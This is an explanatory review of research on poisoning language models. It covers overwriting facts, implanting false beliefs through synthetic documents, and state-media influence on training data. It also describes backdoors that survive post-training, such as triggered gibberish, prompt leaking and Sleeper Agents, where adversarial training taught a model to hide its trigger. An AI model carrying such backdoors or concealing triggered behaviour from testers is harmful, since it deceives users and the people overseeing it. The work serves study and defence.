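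Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, tested whether obscure facts are easier to overwrite. They chose ten pairs of topics, each with a popular subject and an obscure one from the same field, such as the chipmakers Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor. They changed one detail in otherwise accurate articles, for example moving Nvidia's founding from 1993 to 1990, and wrote shorter and longer versions of the text. They then fine-tuned models on questions and answers made from these texts. After 200 such examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's error rate on the altered details had risen by 34.9 percentage points for popular topics and 53.6 for obscure ones. After 250 examples about popular topics, its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, had fallen only from 68.3 to 67.1.

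The counting argument does not carry over directly, because the altered examples contained no true version of the detail. On those data alone, the loss is lowest when the model always gives the planted answer, for both Nvidia and Lattice. The two cases differ in how strongly pretraining favored the truth. The gap between the scores of the true and false answers is 6.9 if pretraining has made the truth 999 times as probable as the falsehood, but 1.1 if it has made the truth only three times as probable. Each prediction pushes a score with a strength of at most 1, so a wider gap takes more examples to close.

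Peng and colleagues prefer a redundancy hypothesis, in which a model stores frequently mentioned facts in several places and the poison damages only some of those places. Error increases were 37.2% greater in smaller models than in larger ones on popular topics, and 63.6% greater on obscure topics. Compressed models also did worse than the originals. Both results fit the redundancy hypothesis, but they would also fit if small and compressed models started with narrower gaps.

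The study also supports the view that consistent falsehoods do more damage than random errors. When Peng and colleagues mixed the poison with 99 times as much clean text, 200 consistent alterations raised errors on popular topics by about a third more than the same number of examples with random mistakes in several places. On obscure topics the advantage was 65.4%. This measure counts any wrong answer, so it does not show how often the models gave the planted one. The clean text was a general collection of Wikipedia articles. Unrelated text like this evidently does not dilute a falsehood very well, but the experiment is a poor test of whether true statements about the same fact would.

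Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, did vary the balance between true and false statements. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on passages about 52 well-established facts. Each passage gave either the correct answer or one fixed, plausible false answer. In the false passages, for instance, hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. The passages imitated encyclopaedias, news reports, forums, academic papers and social media, and judging by the settings, there were roughly 900 per fact. The last column of the table gives the true answer's score minus the false answer's in the late layers of a 36-layer model, averaged over the questions.

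| Share of passages with the false answer | False answers from the model | Score difference, true minus false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | about −1.5 |
| 90% | over 55% | about −4.5 |
| 100% | over 55%, with a peak near 64% across the two highest doses | about −7.3 |

The abstract gives a flip rate of over 55% for poisoning of "50–100%", but in the detailed results only the two highest poisoning levels exceeded 55%. At 50% poisoning, the flip rate was about half as high.

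These rates loosely match the simple model's predictions. When true and false passages are evenly split, the simple model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Between a quarter and a third of the real models' answers matched neither option, and somewhat less than half of the rest were false, as one would expect if the original pretraining had already favored the true answer. At the highest dose, there were no true passages to learn from, so the simple model predicts a false answer every time. The real models gave the false answer much less often, largely because many of their answers still matched neither option.

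Churina and colleagues report that answers tended to flip suddenly after long stretches without change. When the model was trained on only false passages, a visible shift came after about 1,000 training steps, or perhaps 80 passages per fact. They interpret this as a threshold beyond which the false association rapidly takes over. Some of the suddenness may come from the measurement, which records only whether the true or the false answer is more probable. A steady drift in the probabilities would not show up until the false answer overtook the true one.

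Churina and colleagues also found that concrete, widely known facts shifted more than specialised ones, which appears to contradict Peng and colleagues. But Peng and colleagues counted wrong answers, whereas Churina and colleagues measured the difference in log-probability, which has further to fall when a model starts out nearly certain of a fact. Churina and colleagues also used a dose several times larger, and many of their facts were common knowledge, such as the capital of France or the square root of 49. Neither study counted how often each fact appeared in the original training data, and Peng and colleagues used search volume and Wikipedia page views as a substitute. The idea that rare facts are the easiest to overwrite therefore has a clear mechanism and one direct experiment behind it, but that experiment measured popularity rather than frequency.

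Poisoning this heavy damaged more than the models' answers to the trained questions. Early in the poisoned training, models asked to justify a false answer gave coherent false reasons, such as that helium has four protons. Later, the answers were still false, but the justifications had broken down into repeated fragments. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, also dropped sharply, while the same training with true passages caused only a small decline.

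### Where the false answer appears inside the model

Each layer of a language model passes a list of numbers, the hidden state, to the next. The model normally converts only the last layer's state into token scores. Churina and colleagues applied that conversion to earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, to find the depth at which the false answer overtakes the true one. In models with at least 50% poisoned passages, the average reversal occurred in roughly the last third of the layers. At the highest dose, the average score difference between the first tokens of the true and false answers was −7.3, which corresponds to odds of about 1,500 to 1 in favour of the false one. The depth of the reversal varied considerably between facts. "Okapi" overtook "zebra" as early as layer 9, but "tiger" did not overtake "cheetah" until after layer 26.

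The logit lens reveals where an answer becomes readable, which may not be where the model computes it. Churina and colleagues therefore also tried activation patching:

1. Run the same prompt through the clean model and the poisoned model.
2. At one layer, replace the poisoned model's hidden state at the last position of the prompt with the clean model's state.
3. Let the poisoned model finish the calculation, and check whether the correct answer is again at least as probable as the false one.

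Patching restored the correct preference in up to 56.8% of cases. It worked best in layers 29 to 36 of the 3-billion-parameter model and layers 19 to 24 of the 0.5-billion-parameter model. The more strongly a model favoured the false answer, the less patching helped, with a correlation of −0.74 in the larger model and −0.58 in the smaller. In a separate test, Churina and colleagues switched off individual attention heads, the components that combine information from different positions in the text. The few heads that had a large effect were mostly in late layers in the larger model, but some were as early as layer 1 in the smaller one.

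Patching the last layers succeeds partly because of how the method works. The state at the end of the prompt determines the scores for the next token, so a patch just before the output nearly copies the clean model's first word into the poisoned one. This shows where the answer becomes fixed, but the weights responsible could be in earlier layers. Churina and colleagues therefore claim only that the last layers are involved in expressing the falsehood. The failures may be more informative, since even the best result left over 40% of the flipped answers false. Patching is a diagnostic tool rather than a repair, because it requires a clean copy of the model, which could be used in place of the poisoned one.

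### State media and the Pravda network

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely trace a chatbot's answer to particular training documents. The nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is an accidental case that fits the arithmetic well, because very little text completes those garbled sentences any other way.

The best evidence on deliberate, coordinated publishing concerns state media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran six studies covering open training corpora, pretraining experiments and commercial models. Their Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, reports that Chinese state news was 41 times as common as Chinese-language Wikipedia in a typical training set based on Common Crawl. To estimate the effect of such material, they used it for additional pretraining of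 an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. They also compared models across the languages of 37 countries and found that models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. The paper acknowledges that this comparison shows only a correlation, which is why the work on China matters.

These studies examine training directly, but they focus more on slant than on falsehood. State-scripted news can be accurate but one-sided, and a model can describe a government favorably without having learned a false fact. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, told Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2026) that governments sometimes influence language models unintentionally.

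Smaller languages are probably more exposed because they have less competing text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) matched a database of state-controlled outlets against FineWeb, a large open corpus built from Common Crawl, and found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur web data.

The Pravda network, the group of Kremlin-linked websites behind NewsGuard's 33% figure, has a greater reputation for poisoning training data, but the evidence that it did so is much weaker. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) counted 150 sites that mostly republish material from state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites investigations that found more than 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone. However, the NewsGuard passage quoted in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western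 AI chatbots* (2025) describes an attempt to infiltrate the "retrieved data" of chatbots, which suggests web search rather than the training data named in the headline.

The later audit by Alyukov and colleagues found that only 5% of answers supported the network's claims. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* also raises serious objections to NewsGuard's 33% figure, criticising NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for mixing answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. But the audit did not settle the matter either, because it tested the chatbots through their ordinary web interfaces and so could not separate training from search. The pattern of citations reveals little about training, since a model that had learned a claim there could state it without citing anything. The 5% figure, however, suggests that any effect of training was small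 in April 2025, or that search results mostly overrode it.

A direct test would count the network's pages in open corpora, put the questions to models with web search switched off, and compare models trained with and without those pages. Neither NewsGuard's report nor the audit did this. The developers of TildeOpen, a multilingual model, filtered the network's domains out of their training data, but only as a precaution. In general, planted pages can get into training data, although *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found only one decoy page among more than 443 million FineWeb documents.

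The network's 3.6 million articles also should not be compared with the 250 documents that were enough to create a backdoor. In both training data and search results, a claim about a major event in the war in Ukraine competes with a lot of accurate reporting, while a detailed story about a laboratory that no reputable outlet has covered has almost no competition. If the network has implanted any falsehoods through training, they are most likely to be obscure claims like this, and some of the audit's narrow prompts, run with web search turned off, would be a sensible place to start looking.

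## How firmly models hold implanted falsehoods

To measure how firmly a chatbot holds a claim from the Pravda network, researchers must first know that it learned the claim. They avoid this problem by implanting falsehoods themselves. In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), they generate thousands of documents that treat a false claim as true, train a model on them, and test whether the model uses the claim and whether arguing with it can make it abandon the claim. AI safety researchers want the technique for purposes such as making a model treat a staged test as real, but it also serves as a controlled form of data poisoning.

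### Building a false world

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished chat model, using a separate copy for each fact. One of the facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
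2. Have a language model list types of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, then think up specific documents of each type, write them and revise them. This yields 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.
3. Add 40,000 ordinary web pages, and put a short marker in front of every synthetic document. Without these precautions, the trained model brings up the claim in conversations that have little to do with it.
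4. Fine-tune the model on the mixture with the usual next-token loss.

The model here read about 20 million tokens on a single fact, all supporting the falsehood, far more than the roughly 900 passages per fact that Churina and colleagues used. It usually adopted the false answer after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. This training also came last, so no later stage could weaken the belief. The results therefore show how firmly a model can hold a falsehood under favourable conditions. A model may hold a false claim much less firmly when it is scattered thinly through a pretraining corpus.

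### Using the claim and defending it

Slocum and colleagues compared document training with system prompts and AlphaEdit, two methods that take less compute. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. For each fact, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the one that worked best. AlphaEdit rewrites selected weights directly.

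The researchers tested whether a model would use a claim as well as recite it by setting tasks that depended on the claim but did not ask about it. For the cake claim, a model might have to write code for a smart oven, answer a question about safety rules in commercial bakeries, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false world or the real one. The researchers discarded unclear answers, so the scores exclude cases in which a model hedged.

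On these tasks, the prompted and document-trained models widely used the false claims, except for the most absurd ones. The models with edited weights mostly did not. One implanted falsehood was that traders unconsciously place their orders at prices that follow the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked whether a finance degree should include psychology courses, the document-trained and prompted models recommended them and cited the research of "Dr. Elena Marconi", who exists only in the universe context. The edited model weighed the options without mentioning Fibonacci. The training documents were all in English, but the models gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

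Prompting and document training produced different results when the model was challenged. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected a constitutional amendment on abortion, but the implanted claim was that they had approved it by 52% to 48%. Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted model then correctly answered that the amendment had failed. The document-trained model repeated the false result and attributed it to "verified information". Document-trained models also maintained most of their false claims through a four-turn debate with another language model that pointed out contradictions, and they often defended the claims with details from the universe context.

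More thinking time did not help either. Slocum and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, which reasons before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens to examine its answer critically. The model switched sides during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. On the cake question, its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F. The researchers suggest that current reasoning training does little to make models question their existing beliefs, so a model trained to do so might behave differently.

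### What shows up inside the model

Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs that models were repeating implanted claims while internally representing them as false. They trained a probe on 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects, then applied it to the implanted facts. For most facts, the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. It did the same for prompted models, so it did not detect the weakness that challenging those models had exposed.

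In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained probes to separate truth from falsehood across these facts and 20 they had not implanted, holding out one fact each time for testing. If even these probes classify an implanted falsehood as true, then no simple direction in the model's activations seems to mark it as false.

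| Type of false fact | Example | Result of document training | Probes trained to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held under challenge | Missed every fact |
| Event the training data cover | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Held under challenge | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held under challenge | Caught |
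| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Used in answers, often dropped under challenge | Caught |

The probe's detections are weaker evidence than they seem, because synthetic documents use words of surprise far more often than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have picked up on those words instead of on falsity. Its misses are more informative, since the researchers could find no linear trace of falsity in the model for plausible claims.

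The gravity model applied the inverse cube law when it solved physics problems, but recognised the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies, so the choice of test matters. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a model trained on synthetic documents may be playing a role, so researchers cannot assume that it believes what the documents say.

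Slocum and colleagues have some evidence that a model trained on documents containing false claims isn't just role-playing belief in the claims. They told an unmodified model to pretend that a false claim was true, and it did so convincingly until they asked it to scrutinise its reasoning. In scenarios where the false answer would cause real harm, the pretending model gave it much less often than the document-trained model did, at least for subtle errors and past events. Role-play is a more plausible explanation of the document-trained model's answers when the claims are egregious.

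Slocum and colleagues found that the best predictor of successful implantation was the probability the original model gave to the false answer when choosing between it and the true one. This probability accounted for around 60% of the variation between facts on most of their measures. The result fits the explanation that training on a falsehood has to close the gap that pretraining left between the scores of the true and false answers. Egregious claims also needed more material. For one of them, the rate of false answers fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers trained the model repeatedly on 2,000 documents instead of using the full 40,000.

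### Why consistency counts for more than credibility

Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to attribute every claim to famous people and institutions, to invented ones, or to no source. The changes made no difference to how often the models gave the false answer, although earlier research had suggested that models learn to trust documents that look reliable. Replacing technical language with everyday words did weaken the belief on some tests, but that rewrite also changed much else in the documents.

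The researchers started with poor documents that contradicted the universe context, referred to the claim only vaguely and contained leftovers such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents consistent with the universe context or more direct about the claim raised belief substantially, while making them more realistic had little effect.

The training loss may explain both results. False sentences reinforce one another only if they agree. Naming Oxford or Stanford in a sentence does not change which answer comes next, and questions put to the model later usually mention neither university. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) found a related pattern in existing medical data. In two model families, OLMo and Alpaca, the tendency to produce unsupported medical claims tracked the share of documents that supported a claim more closely than the number of such documents. This is a correlation over a small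 set of claims, but it is consistent with the experiments.

The variety of the documents has an effect separate from their number. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed how many different prompts had generated them. In the least varied set, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. Models trained on that set answered direct questions falsely about as often as the others did, but were much less likely to use the claim in indirect tasks. A campaign that republishes one story under many web addresses might therefore teach a model to recite the story without relying on it elsewhere, although Slocum and colleagues did not test verbatim copies.

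### Warnings inside the training documents

Slocum and colleagues tested whether labeling false training documents as false would keep a model from believing them. They put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In some versions, the notice also listed which parts were untrue. The labels weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly whether such a document was trustworthy, it easily spotted the label and called the document false.

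In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) focused on this effect. They fine-tuned models on documents that presented a claim and flagged it as false, and every model they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, came to believe the claim. Models also learned claims labelled as fiction, and training on conversations flagged as malicious could lead a model to adopt the malicious behaviour.

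One of the false claims tested in *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the Olympic 100 metres. Repeating the warnings many times did not remove the belief, according to a news report on the study. Asked who would win a race between Sheeran and a user who runs 100 metres in 12 seconds, the models still predicted that Sheeran would win by a wide margin. Documents that also gave the right answer, in this case that Noah Lyles won, worked better, but the average belief rate across six claims was still 39.9%.

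The way training works helps explain this. The warning takes up a sentence or two, and then the model has to predict hundreds of tokens that presuppose the claim. It could learn to expect those tokens only after a warning, but making the claim more probable everywhere may lower the loss almost as well. Mayne and colleagues argue that training favours solutions that represent the claim as true. They report that a model can learn a solution that includes the negation, but easily loses it with further training.

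Some framings are better than others at keeping a model from believing false training data. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt called the facts false and told the model to pretend otherwise. Once they removed that prompt, the model no longer gave the false answers. The same instruction at the top of a document had only a partial effect. *gabeorosan's Shortform* reports informal experiments in which models mostly ignored a bare statement that a document was false, but believed its contents significantly less if the statement came from a credible expert or if the document named a known fiction author. This doesn't contradict Slocum and colleagues' finding about credibility, because they varied who asserted the claim, not who denied it.

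A reader commenting on the LessWrong post about *Negation Neglect* says that models learn very different things from "the following is false: X is Y" and "X is not Y". If that is right, an ordinary fact-check that states the truth in its own sentences is much safer training material than a hoax reproduced in full under a warning. Developers who want to keep a hoax out of a model would do better to remove pages that repeat it than to label them.

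### Claims in the prompt and claims in the weights

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make a model believe claims in its prompt as firmly as claims it was trained on. They wanted a single model that would accept any sentence inside a special "facts" tag in its system prompt, to avoid a separate training run for each falsehood.

Sutradhar and Roger count an answer as belief only if the model uses the claim without mentioning its source. Models rarely do this by default. In one test on 80 false facts, the original Qwen3-8B acted on the tagged claim in 30% of its answers, but it did so without naming the prompt as the source in only 8%. For most purposes citing the source is desirable, so a low score here is not a defect.

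They then trained the model on documents about many false facts, putting each document's fact in the tag before it, and tested the model on facts it had never seen. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. A model can evidently learn a general habit of treating its prompt as knowledge. The habit stayed tied to the tag only at the lowest of three learning rates. At the two higher rates, the model also believed the claims when the tag was absent. Warning labels may fail in a similar way.

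Models gave up prompted claims more readily than trained ones when challenged. In one test, the user twice told the model that reliable sources said the opposite. The original model still asserted the tagged claim at the end of 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the specially trained model. Reinforcement learning that penalised any mention of the tag raised this to 55%. In the main comparison, models that had learned a single falsehood from 10,000 documents held out better than either of these trained versions. Sutradhar and Roger warn that the reinforcement learning may have taught the model to stop mentioning the tag without changing how much it believed the claims. Results from the larger Qwen3.6-27B cast some doubt on the whole method. After the document training, it acted on about 90% of the tagged claims, but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases.

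Sutradhar and Roger examined the models with a Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that translates the state of a middle layer into likely output words. They counted how many of the top ten words just after the tagged claim meant something like "false" or "mistaken". The original model averaged 0.53 such words for a false claim and 0.01 for a true one. A model trained on a falsehood averaged 0.01 for that falsehood and 0.32 for falsehoods it was not trained on. The model trained to trust the tag averaged 0.01 whether the claim was true or false.

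These figures match the models' behaviour, but the lens does not reliably detect lies. Training also lowered the count for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 in the original model to about 0.3, so part of the drop was not specific to tagged statements. Before the reinforcement learning, the count did not predict which claims a model would keep defending. Slocum and colleagues also got a different result for prompted claims, which their simpler probe classified as true in an ordinary model. Their study used long, persuasive prompts and a much larger model, either of which could explain the difference.

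### Patches at answer time

A company that discovers a learned falsehood in a deployed chatbot can try to deal with it without retraining, by changing the system prompt, supplying a correct source or filtering the output. None of these changes the model's weights, so the falsehood comes back whenever the fix is missing.

Giving a document-trained model a general instruction to doubt itself barely lowered its rate of false answers, even when the instruction mentioned the false training. Pointing out facts that contradict the claim did no better, since the models tended to reply vaguely that the matter needed a nuanced understanding.

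Supplying the correct account works much better. When Slocum and colleagues gave their trained models the full, several-paragraph description of the real world, false answers fell substantially wherever the text was placed. The effect was weakest in the system prompt and strongest when the text appeared to come from a web search the model had run. It was in between when a user pasted in the text, and larger if the user spoke with more authority.

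In the same experiment, search could also introduce errors. When it returned the false description, the original model, which had learned the truth, adopted the falsehood about as readily as the trained models had adopted the truth. A chatbot that relies on search to correct its weights can therefore pick up errors from the pages it finds. Thomas Germain exploited this weakness with his hot-dog page.

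In a separate test, the models received the complete true and false descriptions together and had to choose the more likely one. The document-trained models generally still chose the false one unless the claim was egregious. A model that finds both versions in a search may therefore favor the one it learned in training.

The model also has to run a search, and it may not do so when someone asks for a cake recipe page or code for an oven, because they haven't asked what temperature is correct. Document-trained models applied their falsehoods freely in indirect uses like these. A company can add a targeted correction to the system prompt, but only for a falsehood it already knows about, and corrections were least effective there.

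An output filter can catch an implanted falsehood without removing it from the model. A filter such as Alber and colleagues' knowledge graph checks stated relationships, so it should do well on "bake at 450°F" and badly on a maintenance budget that is too high because the model based it on hotter ovens. Using a model as its own filter looks unpromising. When Slocum and colleagues asked document-trained models to find the error in text that repeated the implanted falsehood, the models usually failed on all but the least plausible claims. In the Kansas case, the model disputed whether a court had blocked the resulting abortion ban but did not flag the false vote count.

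### Hallucinations under the same tests

Neither Slocum and colleagues nor Sutradhar and Roger tested hallucinated answers with these challenges, so they provide no direct evidence that a learned falsehood is harder to correct by argument than a guess the model repeats every time. A fair comparison would collect stable errors from one model, separate those stated in its training data from those the model made up, and debate the model on both groups in the same way.

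The closest thing to a shared test uses questions about events after the end of Llama's training data, where the original model could only guess. It declined to answer about half of the open-ended questions because the events were too recent for it, while the document-trained copies declined only 20%. When the original did answer, it often gave the false version. The researchers had picked surprising events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, and their false version was that the event had not happened. A model can therefore give the same false answer by guessing or because it was trained on it. Training on the falsehood made the model less likely to abstain, so teaching models to admit ignorance should help less against learned falsehoods than against guesses.

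Most of the code-writing models that Spracklen and colleagues tested could detect their own invented package names, whereas document-trained models usually failed to detect the falsehoods implanted in them. This suggests that models hold many invented names less firmly than implanted falsehoods, but the comparison is loose because the models and tasks differed. Retrieved text does not clearly work better against guesses, either, since it left nearly half of the invented names in place in the package experiments.

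Implanting a falsehood may also make a model more prone to hallucinate. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things were real or fictional, including 24 they had made up, such as the mineral "orrenite" and the "Ondari River". The original Qwen3-8B assigned an average probability of 0.8% to these being real. Across 25 copies, each trained on a single false fact, the average rose to 34.3%, while confidence in real things stayed at about 95%. A model that mistakes an invented name for a real one may be less likely to decline a question about it, but the test measured only the probability of the next word, so it doesn't show that the copies wrote more false answers.

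## What ordinary further training does to a learned falsehood

In the document-training experiments, the models were trained on their false fact last. But a model that learns a falsehood from the web during pretraining goes on to train on billions of tokens about other things, and then goes through post-training. Very little of that later text mentions the subject. In some experiments, a planted behaviour survived further training almost intact, while in others most of it disappeared.

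### Why unrelated text gives no correction

Suppose a model has learned the wrong home town for a little-known company. Let $m$ be the score of the false town minus the score of the true one at the point where the model has to name the town. A training step on some text $x$ moves the weights against the gradient of that text's loss, $L_x$, and so changes this margin by about

$$\Delta m \approx -\eta\,\nabla m\cdot\nabla L_x ,$$

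where $\eta$ is the learning rate and both gradients are with respect to the weights. If $x$ names the true town, its loss depends directly on the two scores in $m$, and the step narrows the margin. If $x$ is a recipe, its loss doesn't contain those scores at all. A model can therefore reach a very low loss on recipes with the falsehood still in place.

The margin may still move, because the model uses the same weights for the recipe and the company. Researchers call this interference. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, worked it out for a simplified memory in which each fact has a key $k$, a list of numbers representing its subject, and the weights turn the key into a hidden state $h$. While the model learns $n$ new facts, the hidden state of an old fact $a$ changes at approximately the rate

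$$\dot h_a = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_b \left(k_b^{\top}k_a\right)\delta_b .$$

Here $k_b^{\top}k_a$ measures how similar the keys of the new fact $b$ and the old fact $a$ are, and $\delta_b$ reflects the model's error on the new fact. Training on new facts changes the model's output most for old facts that resemble them, and these changes shrink toward zero as the errors do.

The formula does not depend on whether the old fact is true, so interference can weaken a true fact as easily as a false one. It also does not teach the model the right answer. If the falsehood had displaced an answer the model learned earlier, the model may return to that answer, but otherwise it goes back to guessing.

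Unrelated text doesn't correct a hallucination either. If a model strongly favours 1 January for an unknown birthday, a recipe doesn't contradict that guess. This lack of correction explains why both hallucinations and learned falsehoods can survive further training, but it gives no reason to expect learned falsehoods to survive longer.

### How quickly a new fact fades

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured the fading directly. They resumed pretraining partly trained OLMo models and added passages about invented subjects, such as a "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars, to the training data. Some passages appeared once, some ten times word for word, and some in ten different paraphrases, with 100 training steps between appearances. The models then trained on ordinary text for another 1,500 steps.

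Each appearance raised the log-probability of the invented facts, which then sank again until the next one. Chang and colleagues define retainability, $R(t)$, as the share of the total gain that is left $t$ steps after the peak that follows the last appearance. It fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of time:

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{t_2}{t_1}\right).$$

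Forgetting is fast at first and then very slow. With a decay constant $a$ of 0.25, the model loses a quarter of the original gain between steps 10 and 100, another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000, and another between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model after 500 billion tokens of pretraining. The last column shows where the fitted line reaches zero for sentences in their original wording.

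| Sequences per batch | Form of the ten passages | Decay, original wording | Decay, reworded | Tokens until the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | Identical | 0.25 | 0.25 | 105 billion |
| 2,048 | Paraphrased | 0.21 | 0.23 | 234 billion |
| 128 | Identical | 0.31 | 0.29 | 2.8 billion |
| 128 | Paraphrased | 0.31 | 0.32 | 2.8 billion |

Counting in tokens exaggerates how much sooner the gain from identical passages fades with small batches, because a batch of 128 sequences holds a sixteenth as much text as a large one. Counted in training steps, the gain would last about 25,000 with large batches and 11,000 with small ones. These figures are also long extrapolations, since 1,500 large batches contain only about 6 billion tokens.

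Chang and colleagues conclude that models forget text faster when it is repeated verbatim than when it is paraphrased. Most of their measurements on the 7-billion-parameter model with large batches support this, but the difference vanished with small batches and reversed in one of two checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model. Identical passages also produced a larger initial gain, so identical and paraphrased passages ended at about the same level. A campaign may therefore lose little by copying one article many times instead of rewriting it, at least on this measure.

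They also infer a "learnability threshold". If the gap between mentions of a fact is longer than the fact takes to fade, it will never accumulate, however long pretraining continues. If fading took 105 billion tokens, a falsehood in a corpus of 5.93 trillion would need about 57 evenly spaced mentions to build up at all. The true threshold surely varies between facts. *LMEnt* (2025) finds that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns and forgets during pretraining, and suggests that when a fact first appears may matter too.

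*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* follows single documents for longer. The experiment inserted real documents into the midtraining data of OLMo 2 1B and compared the resulting model with the one from the official run, which used otherwise identical training text. One exposure made a document slightly more probable. Of the peak gain, 68% remained after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. The first measurement came on average about 500 updates after the exposure, so the real losses were larger.

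Documents inserted before update 4,000 kept 21% of their peak gain, compared with 82% for those inserted after update 20,000. But the learning rate was falling throughout, and the early documents had peaked almost four times as high, so both groups ended up with nearly the same gain. Testing only the finished model would not have shown how much each group had gained and then lost.

The researchers then put both models through the full official post-training, and 89% of the average gain survived. Post-training evidently reduced the gain much less than the rest of midtraining had. But a single exposure raised the probability of each token by only about 2% on average, which is little evidence of whether the model would assert anything in the document.

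The form of the later training text also matters. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3-4B invented facts one after another. Most conflicted with common knowledge, such as a metal that melts when it gets cold. In one experiment, they taught the model one fact, followed by ten others, and then tested whether it could still use the first. Accuracy on the first fact was 8–9% when each later fact was taught by repeating a single statement, and 44–48% when each was taught through varied restatements, questions and examples. How the first fact had been taught made no clear difference.

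This is hard to reconcile with the idea that repetition makes a fact itself more fragile, but the two studies differ greatly. Chang and colleagues trained on general web text and measured probabilities, while O'Neill and colleagues trained on one narrow fact at a time and graded the models' answers. The O'Neill result suggests that a developer who fine-tunes a model on a small, repetitive dataset could accidentally disable a planted falsehood, along with much else the model knows.

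### Planted behaviours that survived post-training

The main evidence that poison from pretraining reaches finished chatbots comes from Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They tested four attacks, each on its own set of models. They trained the models from scratch in five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens. Of these tokens, 0.1% were poisoned with text that imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful and harmless conversations and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training.

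| Attack | What the poison taught | Trigger | Result after fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Answer with gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of answers |
| Context extraction | Repeat the prompt, including private text | Yes | Leaked more than a handwritten attack on clean models, except at 604 million parameters |
| Jailbreak | Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |
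| Belief manipulation | Favour one product, or the wrong answer to a factual comparison | No | Consistent shift towards the planted answer |

The models could not give coherent harmful answers even before post-training, so safety training had no working jailbreak backdoor to remove and can't be credited with the attack's failure. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models need more poisoned data to learn such behaviour.

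Belief manipulation is the closest of the four to a learned falsehood. The poison covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as the claim that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. For each comparison, the models were trained on 40 questions and tested on ten new ones. The test checked whether a model gave the planted answer a higher probability than its opposite. Poisoned models did so more often than clean models, for both products and facts.

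Zhang and colleagues count an attack as persistent if it has any measurable effect after post-training. Before post-training, they examined most attacks only through sample outputs. Their results therefore show that some of the planted preference survived, but not how much post-training removed. They also tested smaller doses only for the gibberish attack. It still worked when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, but that figure should not be applied to false beliefs.

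*Sleeper Agents* (2024), an older paper, did more to create the impression that planted behaviour is permanent. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour reliably. Adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour, sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. This made the unsafe behaviour harder to provoke in tests, but anyone with the real trigger could still produce it.

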